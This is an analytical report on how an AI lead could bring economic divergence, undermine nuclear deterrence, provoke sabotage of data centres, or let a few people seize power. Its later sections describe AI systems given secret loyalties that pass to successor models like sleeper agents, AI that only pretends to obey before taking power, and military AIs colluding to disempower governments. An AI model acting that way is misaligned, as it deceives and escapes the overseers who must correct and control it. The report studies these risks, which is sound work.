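Sytsma drew λx uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50, so 62.5% of the draws (0.50 ÷ 0.80) assumed self-reinforcing technology. All of those runs diverge by the model's own tests. The large share of divergent runs therefore mostly reflects the chosen range. Sytsma used that range to explore possibilities and did not claim that every value was equally likely.

The published totals allow a rough correction. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so did (about 5%). Someone who gave self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx) a 10% chance, and accepted everything else in the model, would expect a hundredfold gap in about 13% of cases instead of 51%.

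How likely is a positive λx? *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) finds preliminary evidence that automated research could keep accelerating, but calls that evidence mixed and partly indirect. Acceleration would not be enough, since the leader's lead must also survive copying. Sytsma reached the upper limit of 0.50 by assuming that only the leader automates AI research, that this makes its software progress four times as fast, that half of software progress affects technology in general, and that a quarter of the speed-up remains as a lasting gap:

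(4 − 1) × 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 ≈ 0.53

The 1.4 is the current yearly logarithmic growth rate of AI software. The model then holds λx constant for 20 years, although followers would probably automate their research too.

The calculation also doesn't quite fit the equation. It gives a fixed amount, 0.53, by which the leader pulls ahead each year, but in the model λx multiplies the existing gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's. Beyond that point, the lead grows much faster in the model than the calculation supports. With no other feedback, a 10% lead in technology would grow after 20 years to a ratio with more than 900 digits at λx = 0.5, but only to about 2 at λx = 0.1.

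Sytsma acknowledges that the equations are approximations near a starting point. If followers caught up faster when they were further behind, as they often have in the past, some of the unlimited gaps would become large but finite.

The word "divergent" can also mislead. In the runs that diverged but fell short of a hundredfold gap, the leader ended up only 1.3 times as rich as the follower on average. Starting level, the leader would reach that ratio by growing about 1.3 percentage points a year faster, which is unremarkable by historical standards. The gap might become enormous after another 50 years, but only if the parameters stayed the same throughout.

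The model omits much of what Davidson and the commenters discussed, including alliances, trade in goods, and any political response except the interventions that Sytsma tested separately. It also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that its owners can control it. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China under different assumptions, which give the follower better prospects. The United States keeps its lead while AI helps people work, but China could catch up once AI agents produce things independently, because the simulation assumes that China's agents multiply and improve quickly. Across the two models, the result seems to depend heavily on who can add capable AI workers faster.

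### What could the follower do?

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still prevent a hundredfold gap if it waited until the leader was five times as rich. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. In "ecosystem containment", the follower works with other countries to keep the leader's AI out of their markets, for example through technical standards and government purchasing rules. The table shows how often each strategy prevented a gap that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold by year 20.

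| Strategy | Strength | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Denial works well against a lead that grows through investment because it weakens several parts of the loop at once, but the percentages in the last column come from only about 80 runs. Where strong denial failed to prevent a hundredfold gap, it delayed the gap by an average of 6.9 years without self-reinforcing technology and 1.3 years with it.

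The poor results against self-reinforcing technology are partly due to how Sytsma set up the test. Even strong denial reduces λx by only 0.06, while the positive values of λx range up to 0.50, so in most of those runs the leader's technology would still reinforce itself after the intervention. A follower that could steal the leader's best models or sabotage its data centres might do better, but the model doesn't include a policy that strong.

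The follower might also be unable to carry out the policy, because by the time it intervened, it would be trying to restrict supplies to an economy five times as rich as its own. In today's best-known chip controls, by contrast, the United States, which has the leading models, restricts sales to China. A poorer country could restrict supplies to a richer one only if it controlled something the richer country could not replace, as the Netherlands does through ASML.

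Acting earlier helped, especially against self-reinforcing technology. In runs with that technology, strong denial prevented a hundredfold gap about a quarter of the time when the follower began early, compared with 11.5% when it waited for a fivefold gap. But an early lead that will grow can look much like one that will fade. A follower that waits to find out which it is may lose its best chance to respond, but acting at once may start an economic conflict over a lead that would have disappeared anyway.

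## Could an AI lead overpower other states?

A large enough lead in AI would probably let one country defeat any state without nuclear weapons. Dominating a nuclear-armed rival would be much harder, because the leader would have to destroy or block almost every weapon the rival could fire back, and it could never rehearse the attack. Rivals that feared such an attack might also sabotage the leader's AI projects first.

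### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the claim in June 2024. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series Situational Awareness, argued that countries with superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual work) would completely dominate countries without it.

Aschenbrenner's main example was the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks. Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give a similar advantage, and that "mere months" might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

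The claim about months depends on much faster progress than the claim about years. For a three-month lead to be worth 25 years, military technology would have to advance 100 times as fast as usual. Aschenbrenner forecast a century of progress in less than a decade. For the shorter lead, he suggested quicker methods, such as hacking to shut down a rival's armed forces.

Others have since made similar claims. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Amadori and colleagues quote, that the only country with superintelligence might overwhelm others as the conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Cotra thought even a single company's weapons might threaten the US military. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes a slower scenario, in which cheap AI engineering lets a leading country build enough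 satellites, missiles and interceptors to disarm a nuclear rival by the mid-2030s.

For an actor to overpower other states through an AI lead, AI would have to produce better weapons, and industry would usually have to build them in large numbers. The weapons would have to overcome nuclear retaliation, and someone would have to be willing to use them, or at least convincingly threaten to.

### From better designs to a stronger army

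A short lead in AI would probably matter first in cyberattacks, because hacking tools don't have to be built in factories. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders. An AI model had first broken into a much easier simulated network only eight months earlier. Armed forces will also use AI to find and fix their own weaknesses, and nobody knows yet whether attackers or defenders will gain more.

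Other weapons take longer. Engineers have to test a new interceptor against real missiles, and armies have to learn how to use new weapons. In a preliminary assessment for RAND, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) found that the US military might need to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI.

Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper, even without better robots, because so much of the cost is engineering and paperwork. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000, though its parts may cost only a few thousand. Pimpale cites two rocket companies' accounts, but these don't show that a tenfold fall is likely. The direct cost of what the companies sell is 31% to 51% of their spending, so if AI did all their research and administration at no cost, their total costs would fall by only a half to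 two thirds. To reach a tenth, AI would also have to cut the direct costs by about 70% to 80%. Some of those direct costs are engineers' wages, and Pimpale expects larger savings in defence, where security clearances and regulation raise prices.

Sam Winter-Levy pointed out in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that rivals would also notice large-scale production, such as a country filling the ocean with sensors or building a huge missile defence system. They might not notice if the country only got much better at analysing the satellite images and intercepted signals it already collected.

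### Getting past nuclear retaliation

Nuclear weapons deter an attack as long as enough of them would survive it to devastate the attacker, a capability strategists call a secure second strike. Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, described several ways to undermine it. An attacker could try to destroy all of a rival's weapons at once, cut the rival's leaders off from their launchers, or shoot down whatever the rival fired. The table lists some of their examples.

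| Obstacle for the attacker | How AI might help | How the defender could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Submarines | Combine sonar, magnetic and radar data to pick out faint traces | Jam sensors, play recordings of submarines, stay in guarded home waters |
| Missiles on trucks | Search satellite images and narrow the area to attack | Hide under netting, build dummy launchers, drive faster |
| Command networks | Find software flaws, disrupt warnings and orders | Keep separate networks and deep bunkers, arrange retaliation in advance |
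| Missiles in flight | Predict their paths, recognise decoys, design better interceptors | Fire more missiles and decoys, or deliver weapons by sea |

Submarines may be the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar, the search area covers tens of millions of square miles, and the vessels are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Pimpale thinks a dense network of satellites could expose them. In some conditions, radar can detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers could detect a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow it. Winter-Levy objects that this would take an enormous number of drones, most of which cannot stay at sea for long, and cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable deterrent for at least 20 years. If AI made technological progress ten times as fast, however,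 20 years of progress would take two. Deterrence would then depend on whether the defender had also developed countermeasures faster.

Missile defence has always cost more than the missiles it has to stop. Pimpale imagines a missile that costs $1 million and an interceptor that costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000, the missile would cost ten times as much as the interceptor. But if each missile also released ten cheap decoys that the defence could not tell from the warhead, stopping it would take 11 interceptors, or $1.1 million, and the defender would lose its cost advantage. Cheap interceptors would therefore help much less unless AI also got good at recognising decoys.

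A cyberattack on command networks could delay retaliation while the attacker hunted for submarines and launchers. The attacker couldn't test its software on the real networks, because the test might look like the start of a war. Even a successful attack might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to trigger retaliation if an attack killed its leaders.

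### Why a small chance of retaliation may be enough

Suppose a country has 300 nuclear weapons, and an attacker has the same chance of stopping each one, whatever happens to the others.

| Chance of stopping each weapon | Average number that get through | Chance that none get through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 | almost zero |
| 99% | 3 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 0.03 | 97% |

An attacker that combined methods, destroying 99% of the weapons before launch and shooting down 90% of the rest, would stop 99.9% overall but still run a risk of about one in four of losing at least one city. Real weapons also don't fail independently. A single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, and one good deception could foil the whole attack, but one real breakthrough might expose all the weapons at once.

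According to Winter-Levy, most academic experts think the size of the surviving nuclear force hardly matters for deterrence, because even 10% of Russia's or China's weapons would devastate the United States. US policy has long followed a different view, damage limitation, which holds that losing twenty cities is far worse than losing two. On that view, AI that could destroy 90% of a rival's weapons would matter even if nobody attacked, because it would make American threats more believable.

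The attacker also wouldn't know which row of the table described its situation. It could not test the attack, and its estimates would be accurate only if it had seen through every decoy. A president might therefore have to risk the country on a figure that the defender had been trying to falsify. AI may make decoys harder to see through. According to Perry World House's summary of his argument, the RAND researcher Edward Geist expects AI to improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

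Winter-Levy's main reservation was that rivals may be vulnerable for a while if AI improves faster than they can adapt. The Soviet Union was partly vulnerable between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking its submarines, though never good enough to disarm the country. Such a period could be more dangerous in a very fast intelligence explosion, especially if the rival did not know it was vulnerable.

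Fear of being disarmed is dangerous even if deterrence holds. Countries might build more warheads, drive their missile trucks faster or let junior officers decide to launch, all of which would make accidents more likely. A commentary from LawAI, a research group on law and AI, describes a dilemma for people who want their country to win the race. If advanced AI leaves nuclear deterrence intact, the winner will not rule the world. If AI undermines deterrence, everyone will be in grave danger whoever wins, because countries will take great risks to keep their ability to retaliate.

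### Would leaders use the advantage?

Lalwani imagined telling the president that an AI system knew the location of all of China's nuclear weapons with 100% certainty. The president might not believe it, and might not be ready to launch hundreds of nuclear weapons even if it were true. Pimpale thinks that more accurate missiles could weaken this restraint because they would allow smaller warheads. Pimpale estimates that a successful attack might then kill tens of thousands of people instead of tens of millions, if nobody retaliates.

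The leader might never need to attack, because a rival that believed it had lost its deterrent might give in to threats. But superior weapons don't always bring political control. The United States lost the wars in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite having far better technology than its opponents.

From 1945 to 1949, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not use them to rule the world. Winter-Levy attributes this partly to leaders who did not want another war and thought the public would not accept an unprovoked nuclear attack. When the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the United States and its allies flew in supplies. However, the United States had only about 50 bombs in mid-1948, and the Soviet army in Europe was very large, so American leaders could not have been sure of winning a war.

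An AI leader with automated factories might not be short of weapons, and it would have less reason to hold back if it could disable a rival's forces without mass killing. The American nuclear monopoly shows that a state can have a decisive weapon and not try to dominate everyone, but we can infer little from this one case about what a different government would do.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Kokotajlo drew the opposite lesson from earlier conquests, concluding that a small force with modest advantages in technology and strategy can sometimes conquer large states quickly. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and took the Aztec capital two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with 168 men, although the emperor had an army of tens of thousands nearby. Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian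 Ocean for Portugal with a small fleet. Their technology was better than their opponents', but not enormously so. Europeans also ruled most of the Americas by 1700, well before industrial growth took off, so a country might not need economic dominance before it can conquer others.

These conquests depended on more than technology. Most of the soldiers who besieged the Aztec capital were Cortés's local allies, and smallpox weakened both the Aztecs and the Incas. But epidemics don't explain the Portuguese victories, and an AI leader could also look for allies among a rival's internal enemies. The comparison is weakest for nuclear powers. The Aztecs knew almost nothing about Spain and couldn't attack it, whereas the United States and China watch each other closely and can destroy each other's cities. Kokotajlo's cases are better evidence of what an AI leader could do to countries without nuclear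 weapons.

### Sabotage before the lead grows

*Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, argued that rival states would sabotage any AI project that seemed about to give its owner dominance. They could begin with covert sabotage, go on to open cyberattacks and eventually bomb data centres. If every state expected this, each would have a reason not to race for dominance. The paper called this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

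Despite the name, the rival acts before it is attacked, not in retaliation. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They think sabotage is feasible because frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are difficult to put underground.

Critics object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. Hendrycks has suggested thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as the trigger. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis replied that developers will approach that point gradually and that waiting for it leaves very little time to respond. For example, Claude's share of Anthropic's research has risen quickly, and it is hard to say at what percentage another country should have intervened. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a vague threat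 can still work. The United States has never specified which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, yet no rival has shut down its power grid.

Rivals would also have to know what was happening inside each other's laboratories. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, senior American policymakers said they were surprised, partly because better algorithms had let the company use less hardware. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that a country could miss a real breakthrough or mistake a harmless purchase of chips for one. Even METR, with access to Anthropic's internal data, could not say precisely how much the company's progress had accelerated. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less evidence, and spying on a laboratory could look like an attempt to steal its secrets.

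Sabotage might also fail. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that a country could rebuild its data centres, harden them or spread training across many sites. Abecassis had seen sabotage slow AI development in strategy games about a US–Chinese race, but never stop it, and doubted that a delay would deter a state that hoped to dominate the world. But a delay could prevent dominance. If the leader is three months ahead and sabotage delays it by three months, it loses its lead unless it delays its rival by as much.

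*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that laboratories would need security strong enough to keep their models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to see their progress and sabotage it.

The greatest danger is that sabotage starts a war. In 2018 the US government said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to attack data centres would not be credible. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race itself creates this danger, and that agreed warnings and inspections would reduce it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that a race also raises the risk of escalation, but predicts that deterrence by sabotage will be temporary as chips and algorithms improve. Deterrence would then buy time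 for an agreement but not replace one.

### How officials describe the stakes

American officials describe AI as a contest the country must win. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) called unchallenged global technological dominance a national security imperative. In September 2026, an executive order told federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that the legal definition had not changed, so the new name is not evidence that officials expect the kind of system Aschenbrenner described. Security agencies do take some of AI's effects seriously. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research.

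In November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal Qiushi published an essay, *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026). The essay is not a military plan, and the government also said that month it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards.

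Leaders' belief that an AI lead would be decisive could matter even if it were wrong. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, warn that expecting the first country to gain an overwhelming advantage could drive an all-out race. They propose making the AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack, which would give rivals less reason to try one. Resilience would reassure China less if its leaders feared that nobody could control the result of an American intelligence explosion. That fear would give them a reason for sabotage even if they were confident that their nuclear weapons would deter the United States.

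## How could a few people take control, and how likely is it?

If AI systems did soldiers' work and obeyed only a few people, those people could seize a country without persuading an army to join them. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), published by Forethought under the pen name nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its operators want. Most of the estimated risk involves a head of government.

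### Why rulers need other people

Soldiers can refuse to fire, officials can delay and workers can strike. Gunitsky (2026) points out in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that even a dictator needs censors, police officers and intelligence analysts, any of whom may lie, steal or conspire.

Political scientists model coups as coordination games, according to the LessWrong map of the field. An officer may go to prison for joining a coup that fails or opposing one that succeeds, so each tries to guess what the others will do. In a stable democracy, most expect their colleagues to back the elected government, which keeps them loyal too. Courts and legislatures can also refuse to cooperate, and professional norms discourage officers from taking sides in politics. All of these protections depend on a plotter needing many people.

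A plot that needs many people is also hard to hide. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of exposing it. Five plotters would keep the secret 77% of the time (0.95⁵), but fifty would keep it only 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). If AI systems could do the work of the other 45, the plot would be much more likely to stay secret.

A dictator's most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous. A general who wins wars may be popular enough to lead a coup, so dictators often appoint loyal but mediocre people and govern badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI offers two solutions. It could monitor subordinates more closely, for example by flagging a change in a local official's spending, or it could replace them. Monitoring would require much less capable AI than replacement, but a monitored general can still refuse an order.

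### Loyal AI workforces

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) considered AI that can control robots and surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, weapons development and hacking. They identified three risk factors for a coup: AI workforces that obey one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They did not say how many leaders would want to seize power.

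The first risk factor is that a head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems, and insist that these systems put the leader's orders first, whatever the law required. Armed forces would probably be cautious about this, but fear of falling behind a rival could hurry them. The leader wouldn't need to automate the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough for some past coups, as long as they could keep other forces from intervening.

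Obedient AI in civilian government could also help a leader watch opponents, censor them and spread propaganda. The leader might then take control gradually, without using force. If people went on strike in response, AI could do their jobs.

Even the leader's own supporters would be at risk, because the leader could replace them with AI too. Davidson and colleagues see this as a reason to expect an unusually stable dictatorship. But if the leader still needed human help at the start, supporters who foresaw being replaced would have a reason not to give it. Members of a dominant alliance might similarly fear that a smaller group would later abandon them.

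### Secret loyalties

A foreign government or an official might arrange for an AI system to secretly serve them, but Davidson and colleagues think leaders of AI projects are the greatest danger, especially once AI has replaced most of their researchers.

In one scenario, a chief executive tells an obedient AI workforce to give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Those models help design their successors and pass the loyalty on. The armed forces eventually buy systems descended from these models, test them and find nothing wrong. Only the chief executive needs to know about the loyalty. Thousands of AI systems could share a loyalty that came from a few compromised models, whereas a human spy can betray only one organisation at a time.

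Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have an opportunity to act on it. These demonstrations make it plausible that someone could plant a secret loyalty and that ordinary testing might miss it. They are much weaker evidence that the loyalty would survive several generations of models and that the resulting model would then carry out a complicated plan. The plotter would also struggle to test the plan, because a realistic rehearsal might expose it, a problem similar to that of an attacker planning to disarm a nuclear power.

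Detection depends partly on who has the better AI. A government trying to inspect a model far more capable than its own tools might have to trust the company that built it. If several companies had similar models, the government could use one company's model to inspect another's.

### Exclusive access

The last risk factor is a large gap between the AI available to a few people and the AI available to everyone else. Davidson and colleagues illustrate its possible size by comparing computer chips with human brains. By 2030, the largest AI company might have chips that perform about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI were as efficient as the brain, the company could run between:

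10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million copies

10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion copies

The range is enormous because of uncertainty about the brain, though the authors think the upper end is more plausible. Each copy could work all day and might do a month's thinking or more each day. A person with sole use of such a workforce could ask it to plan a political campaign, find loopholes in a constitution or develop weapons, without employing anyone who might inform the police.

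Exclusive access would also make the other two risk factors worse. A head of state could get expert advice on how to introduce loyal military AI without alarming anyone, and a chief executive could use the best models to hide a secret loyalty from weaker models.

In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. The company instead gave it to selected organisations to secure their software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, a severe critic of the industry who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone, and two co-authors describe the programme in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026) as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the model was a real jump in the ability to exploit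 software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but that it was unclear how much it helped in practice with finding them.

Project Glasswing shows that a company can build a model with dangerous abilities and choose who can use it. Anthropic announced the programme publicly and shared the model with outside organisations, so it is not an example of a few people hoarding AI to gain power. On June 9 Anthropic also released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

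However, Davidson and colleagues expect that people who want exclusive access for themselves could also cite security. The stated reason is therefore weak evidence of the motive. Outsiders could learn more from how many independent organisations have the model, whether anyone can inspect how its developer uses it, and whether the restriction ends once the danger passes.

### Who might take control?

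Researchers disagree about whether company leaders or heads of state are the greater concern, and about whether power would concentrate through a deliberate seizure or mainly through economic forces (Hadshar, *New 80k problem profile*). These routes face different obstacles.

| Who acts | How they might gain control | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| A company's leader | Build secret loyalties into AI, or keep the best systems for private use | The company's own government, staff and competitors |
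| An elected head of government | Replace officials and soldiers with obedient AI, and weaken opponents | Courts, elections and dependence on AI companies |
| An autocrat | Overtake the democracies in AI and then dominate them | Other countries' AI and weapons |
| A head of government and a company together | Combine the state's authority with the company's AI | Distrust between them, courts and rival companies |
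| A wealthy few, without a coup | Gain influence as AI makes other people's work less valuable | Voters, as long as elections still affect policy |

A company's leader would start with the most direct control over the models. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that corporate governance was not designed to restrain political power. Aligning a company's AI to its chief executive would probably result in autocracy in practice. Aligning it to the company's formal decision-making process would be safer, but the chief executive might outwit the board or collude with it.

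Forethought tentatively concludes that a government should lead the first AGI project. This is in tension with nonplus's finding that most of the risk involves heads of government. A company's leader is less likely to succeed in taking control, partly because the government can intervene from outside. If the government ran the project, that check would disappear, and the head of government might gain direct command of the best AI.

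An elected leader has the advantage of already being in office, and 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* describes how one could use surveillance and law enforcement to subdue the opposition. Davidson and colleagues think it more plausible that someone would first seek a moderate amount of extra power than set out to become a dictator, perhaps believing that a rival would misuse AI. Each step might then look like a response to an emergency, and opponents would struggle to agree on when to resist.

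80,000 Hours also considers military leaders. A general who could make military AI personally loyal would no longer need to worry about soldiers mutinying. A hostile foreign government might try to do the same from outside.

An autocrat already rules at home and doesn't need a coup, although loyal AI could make the regime more secure. Overtaking the democracies in AI would be harder. An autocracy would have to take the lead from American companies by doing better research, getting more chips or stealing what it needed.

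A head of government and a company can each remove the other's main obstacle by working together. The company no longer has to fear the state, and the head of government gets AI that officials could not build. But each would have to trust a partner who might soon be able to take control without them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government and a company can disagree even about ordinary military contracts.

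### Oligarchy without a coup

Hadshar described a slower route in an interview with 80,000 Hours, in which elections continue and the candidate who offers the most attractive material benefits wins. Most voters are content because they are getting richer. Meanwhile, a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and investment and shapes the news people see and the ideas they believe.

In this scenario, nobody gives an illegal order for soldiers or judges to refuse. Protections against a coup would be of little use, because they depend on people recognising that one is happening. Voters could still reverse the change as long as they could organise and their votes mattered. This route would also need some further process to get from an oligarchy of thousands of wealthy owners to control by fewer than 25 people.

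### From one country to the world

Most of these routes begin with control of one country. In the forum post *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar suggest that the best way to take over the world might be to first stage a coup in the country with the most advanced AI, probably the United States. The new ruler could then try to outgrow other countries, disarm them or stop them from developing powerful AI.

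Going from control of one country to economic and military dominance over the world would be very hard. As 80,000 Hours points out, no country earns more than a quarter of world output, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies. A coup in the United States would not disarm China or Russia, and could frighten allies that supply parts the American AI industry needs. An estimate of the chance that a few people control the future therefore has to include the chance that they overcome these obstacles. A dictatorship in one country would be more likely, and would be a disaster even if it spread no further.

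### Who could stop them?

Rich democracies have been very durable. The political scientist Adam Przeworski observed that no democracy richer than Argentina was in 1975 had ever fallen. The LessWrong map puts that threshold at roughly $14,000 in today's money, though its author thinks Turkey may be an exception. The United States is several times richer than that, so judging by past experience, a successful coup there would be very surprising.

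The record is less reassuring about a future in which AI has replaced most soldiers and officials, because every democracy in it depended on people who could refuse orders. It is good evidence that these protections work, but it doesn't show what would happen without them. The LessWrong map adds that wealth may protect democracy partly because workers have bargaining power, which they could lose if AI did their jobs.

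Employees still have a lot of bargaining power inside AI companies, and at Anthropic they lead most of the research. A chief executive who wanted a secret loyalty built into a model would have to get it past some of them, and any of them could tell a journalist or the government. The government could then block the company's models, as it did to Anthropic in June. This protection will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer staff will be left who could refuse.

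Competitors could also help to stop a plot. While the leading companies' AI remains only months apart, a plotter at one of them could expect opponents to have similar AI. Davidson and colleagues agree that a single leading project would be much more dangerous, but they still see a serious risk with several. For example, a president who controlled the army might defeat a court that had equally good AI.

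Ordinary citizens could also use AI to defend themselves. In *AI and democracy*, Page (2026) imagines AI agents that check whether politicians' claims are supported by evidence and consistent with their earlier statements. This would make it harder to deceive voters. It would help less against someone who no longer needed their votes, or who could decide which AI systems voters were allowed to use.

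AI may also be a worse tool for dictators than they expect. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that it has inherent weaknesses despite its reputation for making repression cheaper and more precise. Gunitsky recalls a fable by Stanisław Lem in which a robot king kills his ministers and extends himself into every part of his capital so that nobody is left to betray him. His own dreams then conspire against him. A dictator who replaced every subordinate with AI would still have to trust the AI and whoever built and maintained it. If the AI systems all shared a flaw, they might fail together, which human subordinates rarely do.

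### The Forethought estimate

On November 26, 2026, Forethought's newsletter published nonplus's estimates for the main routes to control by fewer than 25 people. The two largest were for an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and for a democratic head of government teaming up with a leading AI company. The table divides the total by whether a company's leader acts alone, and its second row is the total minus the first row.

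| Routes | Chance |
|---|---|
| A company's leader without a head of government | about 8% |
| All other routes, including the two largest | about 15% |
| All routes | about 23% |

nonplus gave company leaders a lower figure mainly because their own government could see a company becoming too powerful and had the means to stop it. Even so, they account for about a third of the total. A government that failed to notice what a company had built, or noticed too late, would provide much less protection.

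To reach these figures, nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates. The ranges around the figures are wide. Breaking a scenario into steps can expose inconsistencies in someone's beliefs, but it doesn't add evidence, and small differences in the inputs can change the result a lot. If a route requires four steps, and each has a 60% chance once the previous ones have happened, the route has a 13% chance. At 40% per step, it has less than a 3% chance. Few people could give a good reason for choosing 60% over 40% for an event that has never happened.

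The 23% applies only if superintelligence arrives this century and alignment is solved, so the overall chance is 23% multiplied by the chances of those two conditions. The beliefs in this table are invented.

| Chance of superintelligence this century | Chance of then solving alignment | Resulting chance of control by fewer than 25 people |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 17% |
| 80% | 50% | 9% |
| 50% | 30% | 3% |

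These results leave out worlds that don't meet the conditions. A small group might seize power with less advanced AI, or with AI that only pretended to obey. Davidson and colleagues think the second kind of coup could succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. Cotra adds that misaligned AI systems in the American and Chinese armed forces might cooperate to disempower both governments, which would leave no human ruler.

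The routes also depend on some of the same assumptions, so their probabilities are not independent. Take five imaginary routes with a 5% chance each. If they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Now suppose that all five require AI to replace soldiers and officials almost completely, and that this has a 50% chance of happening. Each route then has a 10% chance if it happens and none if it doesn't. The total hardly changes:

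50% × (1 − 0.9⁵) ≈ 20%

But this forecast is an average of 41% and zero, so good evidence about whether AI could replace soldiers and officials would move it a long way up or down. A moderate total may therefore hide disagreement about that question, which affects every route.

In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford mocks the habit of answering complicated questions about AI with made-up numbers. He was writing about human extinction, but the complaint applies here too. The 23% figure is one person's judgement, and nobody can check it against a record of similar events. The reasons nonplus gives for considering heads of government more dangerous than company leaders are still useful, because other people can dispute them without settling on a percentage.

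The forum post *Concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a very different number from nonplus's, a more than 50% chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default. It argues that AI displaces workers faster than public awareness, legislation and democratic pressure can respond, and uses a simulation to suggest that the opportunity to intervene closes around 2027. The post acknowledges that it is probably wrong in specific ways. Its figure also describes a different outcome from nonplus's, because a world of a hundred separate dictatorships could count as stable autocracy even though no group of 25 people would control the future.

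### What a panel of experts thought

In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The experts placed power centralisation among the five most severe risks for the next five years. They gave it more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even if governments and companies took pragmatic steps to reduce the danger.

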